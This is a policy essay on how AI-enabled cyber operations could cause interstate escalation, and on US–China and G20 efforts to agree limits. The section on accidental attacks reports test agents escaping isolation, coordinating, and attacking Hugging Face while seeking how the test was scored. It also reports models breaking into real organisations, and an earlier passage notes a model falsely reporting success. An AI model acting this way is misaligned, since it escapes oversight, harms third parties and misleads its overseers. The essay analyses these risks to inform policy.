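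The paper's strongest cases are operations against Iran that it attributes to Israel. One disabled about 80 per cent of the country's roughly 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021, and another about 70 per cent in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences. The attacks are good evidence that an attacker can strike the same target twice, but much weaker evidence about AI. The first came a year before ChatGPT, and the paper's public evidence of Israeli AI use concerns intelligence analysis and choosing targets for air strikes. These cases suggest that skilled people had already achieved some of what the paper expects from AI.

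The paper also found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. In June 2025 hackers destroyed data at an Iranian bank four days after Israeli air strikes began, so the hack added to a war already under way. Both lead authors work for companies that sell security products or services, and one of them, Dreadnode, builds offensive agents.

If Bahrami and colleagues are right, escalation could become either less or more likely. A state with a powerful cyberattack ready has less need to use missiles, but a cyberattack that does as much damage as a missile is more likely to provoke a missile strike in response.

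There are six main ways AI might make a conflict more likely or harder to contain, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| What could happen | Main public evidence |
|---|---|
| A state mistakes defensive spying for preparation to attack | Real intrusions, but no known war |
| A state attacks early because its exploit may soon stop working | Reasoning, with some data on how long exploits last |
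| Automated responses outrun human decisions | Reasoning |
| A state thinks an enemy is interfering with its nuclear forces | War games and one relevant false alarm |
| A state sabotages a rival's AI project | Reasoning, with Stuxnet as a partial precedent |
| A victim blames a state for an AI agent's accident | Real accidents in 2026, but reasoning about how a state would react |

### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

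Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains how two states that only want to defend themselves can end up threatening each other. One state fears its rival's hackers, so it breaks into the rival's networks to find out what they are planning. The rival discovers the intrusion but cannot tell whether its purpose is to spy or to prepare an attack. The rival therefore assumes the worst and breaks into more of the first state's networks, which gives the first state even more reason to be afraid.

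The first steps do happen. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into computers used by Chinese hackers and learned about their targets, which helped it defend American networks. This would have looked to the Chinese like any other American intrusion.

AI could make the problem worse in two ways. Agents would let a state break into many more networks at once, so its rival would find more intruders. They could also make an intruder's purpose harder to judge. Investigators can take conventional malware apart to see whether it was built to steal files or wreck machinery, although this may take too long in a crisis. But an AI agent might do either, depending on its latest instructions. Just Security describes agents that stay on a compromised machine and pick out the most valuable documents for their controllers. A victim who found one could not be sure that it would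 only collect documents.

The best argument against expecting escalation is that states have been finding each other's hackers in their networks for decades and have usually responded with patches, sanctions and criminal charges. When the United States announced that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had prepared to disrupt American infrastructure, it published advice on how to remove the group.

That was in peacetime, but Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines a possible US–China crisis, where any effect of cyber capabilities on the use of force should be easiest to see. During a dispute over Taiwan, for instance, an old intrusion in a port's computers could look like the first move in an invasion. This is a reasonable way to test the theory, but the crisis they studied hasn't happened.

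### Using an exploit before it disappears

A state might also attack early because it expects to lose the ability to attack later. Exploits stop working once the flaws they rely on are fixed, and AI systems that constantly look for flaws could make that happen sooner.

A state may have an exploit for an enemy's air-defence network when a 30-day crisis begins. If such exploits last 6.9 years on average, as in RAND's study, the state has about a 1 per cent chance of losing this one during the crisis. If AI makes flaws come to light ten times faster, the chance rises to 11 per cent, which is still little reason to start a war.

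General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, gave a much shorter lifespan in 2019 remarks quoted by Borghard and Lonergan, saying that his forces' capabilities "rarely last 6 months". If exploits last six months on average and fail at random, the chance of losing the exploit during the crisis is 15 per cent, and a tenfold speed-up raises it to 81 per cent. On these figures, the pressure to attack early depends heavily on what sort of tool a state has. RAND measured how long flaws stayed secret, whereas a working military capability also needs access to the target, which a routine network change can cut off.

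A state that attacks early to avoid losing an exploit may expose it by using it and have none left for later in the conflict. AI also makes replacements easier to build, so a state with a strong model has less reason to hurry. The pressure to attack early would probably be greatest on a weaker state that had spent years getting into one important network and faced an enemy that was rapidly fixing vulnerabilities with AI.

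There is no well-documented case of a state attacking early for this reason. That isn't very reassuring, since a government that did so would be unlikely to say why.

### Responses faster than human decisions

Borghard and Lonergan's argument depends partly on the pauses between attacks. If agents can find a new way into a target within hours, those pauses become much shorter.

A very small risk of escalation in each exchange of cyberattacks can become large when AI agents carry out hundreds of exchanges without a commander watching. Suppose each exchange between two states has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing something that one of them cannot ignore, such as shutting down a hospital. With one exchange every two weeks, the risk over a month is about 0.2 per cent. With one every hour, there are 720 exchanges and the risk is about 51 per cent. This calculation treats exchanges as independent, which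 real ones would not be, and people would probably step in long before the 720th.

Just Security reports that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption". Japan's active cyber defence law lets the police and armed forces disable an attacker's server without prior approval in an emergency. That server may be a hijacked computer belonging to a company in a third country. If a Japanese AI agent disabled it within seconds, that country's defensive agents might treat Japan as the attacker.

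Most automated defence is much less dangerous, because an agent that disconnects its own side's computers doesn't harm anyone abroad. Japan's law also leaves the decision to officials, and the American strategy does not say that agents may strike back without human approval. The danger depends on whether governments let agents act outside their own networks, and on how much time people have to stop them.

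### Intruders in nuclear command systems

The worst outcome would be a nuclear war that neither side intended. A nuclear power needs radars and satellites to warn it of an attack, and communications to send orders to its forces. These systems increasingly depend on digital technology. In 2017 the United States began a programme to modernise its own, with more than $77 billion to replace old equipment.

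James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, describes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* three ways in which a government might wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces:

- **It mistakes spying for an attack.** Each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, so it has a defensive reason to watch the other's command network. The target may think that the intruder is there to block its orders.
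- **Malicious software spreads too far.** An operation against ordinary military computers reaches nuclear ones by accident. This is more likely where the same system serves both purposes, as some American early-warning and communications systems do.
- **It blames the wrong country.** China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear systems. During a crisis with one of them, officials might not have time to find out which was responsible.

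In each case, a government that fears losing its weapons may feel pressure to use them first. It would more likely threaten to use them or move them out of their bases, and its opponent could misread that too.

The third mistake has nearly happened with conventional forces. In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official at the time, said officials had "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

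A government could also believe it is under attack when it isn't. Unlike a missile strike, a good cyber attack on a command system might leave no sign until somebody tried to use the system. An enemy's reputation for skilled AI hacking could therefore be enough to make officials suspect an attack when an old computer breaks down.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers accidental nuclear escalation unlikely but perhaps the most serious risk from autonomous agents, because AI makes intrusions more frequent and agents less predictable. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, stresses that nuclear systems are hard to get into and control secretly. But Lindsay (2019) also thinks attempts could cause confusion and miscalculation, and even an attempt that fails technically can frighten the other side.

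Nobody has much data on cyber operations against nuclear forces. A researcher interviewed for the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) complained that people fill the gap with analogies to Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September, which may direct attention to scenarios that will never happen.

War games provide better evidence. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players into 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong rival over a piece of territory, first in a mild crisis and then in a more serious one. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups:

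| | Own nuclear command system is vulnerable | Own system has no known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Has an exploit for the rival's system** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Has no exploit** | Group 3 | Group 4 (control) |

The researchers found no immediate increase in readiness to launch among teams with a vulnerable system, which counts against the idea that fear of losing control causes early nuclear use. Teams with an exploit were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear weapons. Teams with a vulnerable system sometimes responded by letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons or by automating the launch. This makes it harder for an enemy to block an order, but also makes an accidental launch more likely.

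These results are evidence against the simplest version of Acton's argument, in which a frightened government launches quickly, but they don't rule out his other routes to escalation. The players knew that no one would die, and the researchers told them whether they had a vulnerability, which a real cabinet would have to guess.

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, whose work Schneider and colleagues discuss, point out that a secret exploit gives its owner a brief advantage and a reason to follow it up with conventional forces. Because the exploit has to stay secret, the enemy doesn't know how weak its position is and may refuse to back down. The finding about overconfidence matters for AI because a general may order an attack if he believes an AI system's assessment that it can switch off the enemy's missiles for an hour. Such an assessment could be wrong. In the GTG-1002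 campaign, for example, the model sometimes produced false reports of success.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

States could also fight over AI itself. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, considered this risk in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because the first state to have it might dominate the rest. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.

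"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, for a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI. Sabotage might begin with secret interference in a model's training, escalate to open cyber attacks on data centres and their power supply, and end in air strikes. The paper recommends that governments make this sequence clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. The hope is that states will then give up the race because they know their rivals would not let them win.

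Sabotage stops a project only if a rival notices the project in time, the sabotage succeeds, and the victim gives up instead of trying again. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of all three happening is only about a third.

Critics doubt each step. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that states would struggle to see how close a rival was. An important advance in AI might be a better training method that only a few people know about, which would be harder to detect than the tremor from a nuclear test. In 2025, three RAND analysts also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate if the other attacked. With AI, a state would have to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence, to stop something that had not yet happened.

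Sabotage may also achieve less than intended, as the closest precedent suggests: Stuxnet at best slowed Iran's nuclear programme. A developer could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy and move part of the work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage would also encourage states to hide their projects and finish them quickly, which the proposal is supposed to prevent.

The best defence of the proposal is that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts it. A state that feared losing everything might attack data centres anyway, so both sides would be better off knowing roughly where the limits were. This is a good reason to discuss the limits, but not to expect sabotage to keep the peace. No state is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a rival's frontier model, so the whole debate rests on reasoning rather than precedent.

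### When nobody ordered the attack

Until the summer of 2026, many people would have dismissed the idea that an AI system could break into a foreign organisation by accident. That spring, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational".

Hugging Face, the American company whose website many developers use to share AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore identified the likely source nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

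METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody at Hugging Face could have guessed this from the attack, because hundreds of coordinated intruders look to a victim like the work of a well-staffed intelligence service.

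Anthropic took longer to discover and disclose its own accidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in September.

The companies involved could work out what had happened, and there was no military crisis at the time. But if an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese naval supplier during a confrontation over Taiwan, China would see an American intrusion into a military target. It would have little reason to think the US government was unaware of it, especially since American intelligence agencies work with some of the same companies.

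AI can also mislead investigators about who attacked. Besides the clues that Murphy and Stone expected it to remove, it may hide an attacker's native language if a model writes the messages, according to CSIS. It can also make a small attacker look like a large one. CSIS reports that in 2025 and 2026, one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Investigators who assumed that only a state could do this would have started by looking for the wrong kind of attacker.

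The strongest objection is that accidents by AI companies may be easier to explain than most intrusions. Developers keep records of what their agents do and have good reasons to admit a mistake once they find it, so a government that waited would probably learn the truth. Nine days is quick compared with SolarWinds, where the White House took about four months to formally blame Russia.

But a government under pressure may not wait nine days, and it may not believe the explanation. A state that had attacked deliberately could also claim that its agents had escaped from a test. To check such a claim, the victim would need the developer's records, and a company that tests secret models is unlikely to hand them to a foreign government during a crisis.

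## Can states agree on limits?

States have agreed on some limits to what they do in each other's networks, but no one can make them comply. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote eleven norms for peacetime. The best known is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Others are that states should not harm foreign cyber emergency teams or knowingly let attackers work from their territory, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

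All eleven UN cyber norms are voluntary. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on every member to follow them, and working groups open to all members discussed them until July 2025. The members then agreed to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so Russia, China or the United States can block a stricter rule. The UN also keeps a directory of officials governments can contact during a cyber attack, which more than 100 countries have joined.

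The norms leave out much of what states do. They don't forbid espionage. They may not forbid Volt Typhoon's intrusions either, because nobody has reported that the group damaged anything.

### Albania in 2022

In July 2022 attackers destroyed data on Albanian government systems, and the government had to take its online services down. The outage mattered more because Albania had closed most of the counters offering the same services in person within the previous few months. Microsoft and the FBI both concluded that the Iranian state was responsible, which Iran denied. The FBI also found that the intruders had been inside the systems for about 14 months.

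In September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. The White House said the same day that Iran had disregarded the norm on critical infrastructure, and the US Treasury then imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days another attack hit the computers Albanian police use at the border, and Albania again blamed Iran.

The norm did not protect Albania, and no UN body punished Iran. The norm gave Albania's allies an agreed standard to judge Iran by, but they had to choose the penalty and deal with the consequences themselves. One case cannot show that the norms are useless, since nobody can count the attacks that states decided not to launch.

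### Why nobody can count exploits

New START, the US–Russian treaty that ran until February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. The country being inspected covered the warheads so that inspectors couldn't learn how they worked.

An inspector who sees enough of an exploit to confirm that it works can also use it or get the flaw patched, because the design is the weapon. Cryptography partly solves this problem. In 2020 the security company Trail of Bits described how someone could prove that they had a working exploit for a small program without revealing it. But a treaty would need proof that a state has no exploits beyond those it declared.

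Destroying exploits would prove nothing either, because a state could delete a thousand of them in front of inspectors and secretly keep copies. The number destroyed would also mean little, since one exploit for Windows may be worth more than a hundred for a program that few people use.

A ban on research would hurt defenders, because looking for flaws to fix is much the same work as looking for flaws to exploit. This overlap is why the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement found it hard to define a dangerous tool.

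### What AI makes easier to see

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than writing an exploit. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, so the site would need its own substation and be visible in satellite images. Only a few companies make such chips. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power, so a treaty between them would cover most of it.

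Inspectors might also be able to check what the chips had done. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The owner would give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site were doing undeclared work, a random check of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The method would not detect work on chips the inspectors did not know about.

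It would still be very hard to ban training for cyber attacks alone. If AISI is right that attack skills are largely a by-product of general progress, the two states would have to limit general AI, which neither wants to do. Inspectors would also struggle to see how a state used a finished model, because the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary server room. Better methods halve the computing power needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months, so a fixed limit on computing power would soon allow the models it was meant to stop. A treaty could therefore slow the next generation of models more easily than it could limit attacks with existing ones.

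### Comparing the proposals

Most current proposals don't involve counting anything. Just Security argues that a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents is unlikely to succeed because states have too much to gain from them, and notes that governments have not agreed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons either. It recommends narrower promises. The table lists two of these, along with ideas from other sources.

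| Proposal | What each state would have to do | How the other side might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis channel | Name an office that answers at any hour and can reach its leaders | It calls and nobody answers |
| Notice of accidental breaches | Make AI developers report accidents quickly, then pass the reports on | It finds an intrusion and traces it to a company that had said nothing |
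| No attacks on hospitals | Restrain its own hackers, and criminals on its territory | It sees the damage but may not be able to prove who did it |
| No attacks on nuclear command | Keep its hackers out, including those who only want to spy | It may find an intruder, or never know |
| Joint model testing | Agree on tests and share methods or results | It sees that a public model has no results, but cannot see a secret model |
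| Shared disclosure of flaws | Report flaws in widely used software, even useful ones | A flaw that the state kept turns up in an attack |
| Limits on autonomous operations | Have a person approve certain actions | It usually can't, because the attack looks the same either way |

A simple rule shows why the last column matters. Suppose q is the chance that the other side notices a breach and traces it, v is what the agreement is worth to the state that breaks it, and g is what that state gains from the breach. A purely selfish state keeps its promise when:

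q × v > g

If q is 50 per cent, the agreement must be worth more than twice as much as the breach, and if q is 2 per cent, more than 50 times as much. By this measure, a promise to spare hospitals is much more likely to be kept than a promise to report every flaw.

Most attacks on hospitals come from criminals, though, so a government could break this promise by tolerating them and then deny knowing about them. A pledge about nuclear command would require each state to say which systems the pledge covered, because some serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and that list would be useful to an attacker.

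How quickly one country can warn another of an accident depends on how quickly the developer detects and reports it. OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most incidents it defines as "critical". A company that took as long as OpenAI to detect an attack could therefore tell the state government 24 days after the attack began and still comply. Other countries might be warned only after that.

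Some of these steps are worth taking even if the other side cheats. A proposal in Just Security would require senior American officials to approve risky operations by autonomous agents in advance, based on a written risk assessment, much as they already do for covert action. That would make an American accident less likely whatever China does. A crisis channel also takes little to set up, but it helps only if both sides use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

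Disclosing flaws falls somewhere in between. A state that reports a flaw in Linux protects its own users as well as its rival's, but loses a chance to spy. China's 2021 rule on reporting flaws would hinder a direct exchange between governments, but each side could still report flaws to the product's maker.

### The September agreement, in two versions

At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

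The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry would not confirm either account. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to say "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses the two terms interchangeably, so the difference may be only a matter of taste. But a written agreement limited to "super intelligence" would need to define the term, or one side could argue that the agreement did not cover the cheap open-weight models that many attackers use.

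The two governments also seem to disagree about which meeting was their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said it had already taken place during trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The American side described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. More importantly, the same article reports that Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

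Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These dangers come from accidents or third parties. Neither government has publicly said that the talks will cover what its own hackers do to the other country.

The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in September that the two sides had announced the channel without setting a start date or saying which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November talks to settle these questions. It also called for a deadline for reports and consequences for a state that failed to make them (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

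It is unclear whether those talks took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in November that both sides had confirmed them for the 27th. Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on the 24th, still expected them that month. No account of a meeting had emerged by early December. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the talks.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

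Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise.

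VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. China's account of the meeting said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar but clearer agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

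Even a strict agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI might change little in cyberspace. The GTG-1002 operators left most of the work to Claude, but they could say humans were involved because they chose the targets. It is also unclear whether spying counts as a "military action". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

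### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). On 30 November he set out four safeguards for what he calls the Manchester Compact, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026):

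- people can intervene when AI goes wrong
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent bodies check models for safety
- safeguards prevent misuse

As of early December, no other government is known to have accepted this proposal. AISI is due to suggest standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and the Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says few people know what form the compact will take. It expects Burnham to begin private talks instead of making a major move in Miami, where Trump will hand over the G20 presidency.

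Burnham would need both the United States and China to agree. One senior figure in the British discussions suggested starting with a "coalition of the willing" instead. That would be easier, but a coalition without those two countries would leave out nearly all the companies that build frontier models.

The G20 has done similar things before. In April 2009, under Britain's chairmanship, it created the Financial Stability Board, which still writes financial standards that countries put into their own law. In 2015 its leaders endorsed the idea of norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and said no country should steal trade secrets by hacking, but this added little to what states had already promised elsewhere.

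The four safeguards are mostly about developers. They could make accidents rarer and make it easier to give notice of accidental breaches, but they would not stop an intelligence service from using an approved model to break into a foreign ministry. Britain has put the agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting might keep British rules from clashing with other countries', but Burnham will be asking other countries to make developers report incidents before Britain makes its own developers do so.

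### Whether shared danger is enough

Sceptics argue that a promise nobody can check restrains only the side that keeps it. They can point to the same week in November, when new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Bessent said afterwards that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this is unlikely to accept a limit that helps China catch up.

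The last US–China agreement on hacking gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether states can agree on limits. In September 2015 the two governments promised not to hack for trade secrets to help their own companies. The security company FireEye found the following year that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun more than a year before the deal. In late 2018 an NSA official said China had gone well beyond what the deal allowed. The agreement may have helped for a while, partly because the United States had threatened sanctions and private companies could report what they found in their own networks. Neither would help much in limiting a secret stock of exploits.

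Supporters of cooperation reply that the United States and China share vulnerabilities. Offices in both countries run much of the same software, WannaCry hit both, and a criminal can aim an open-weight model at either. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California or Beijing, both governments benefit from knowing that it was an accident. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says one purpose of the dialogue is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warns against illusions about their differences.

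Rivals have made such rules work before. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or require inspections. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints. But identifying an intruder in a network is harder than identifying a ship that has cut across another's path.

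Mutual vulnerability gives states less reason to refrain from attacks than to share warnings. It did not stop Volt Typhoon, and a state that expects to patch its systems faster than its rival may think it can withstand a cyber conflict. Accidents and criminal attacks give neither government an advantage worth protecting, so states should find it easier to agree to share warnings about them.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two governments could work through such scenarios together without revealing an exploit. The attack on Hugging Face would be a good first case because OpenAI and METR have already published what the agents did. Officials could discuss what each government would have thought and whom it would have called if the victim had been a Chinese company.
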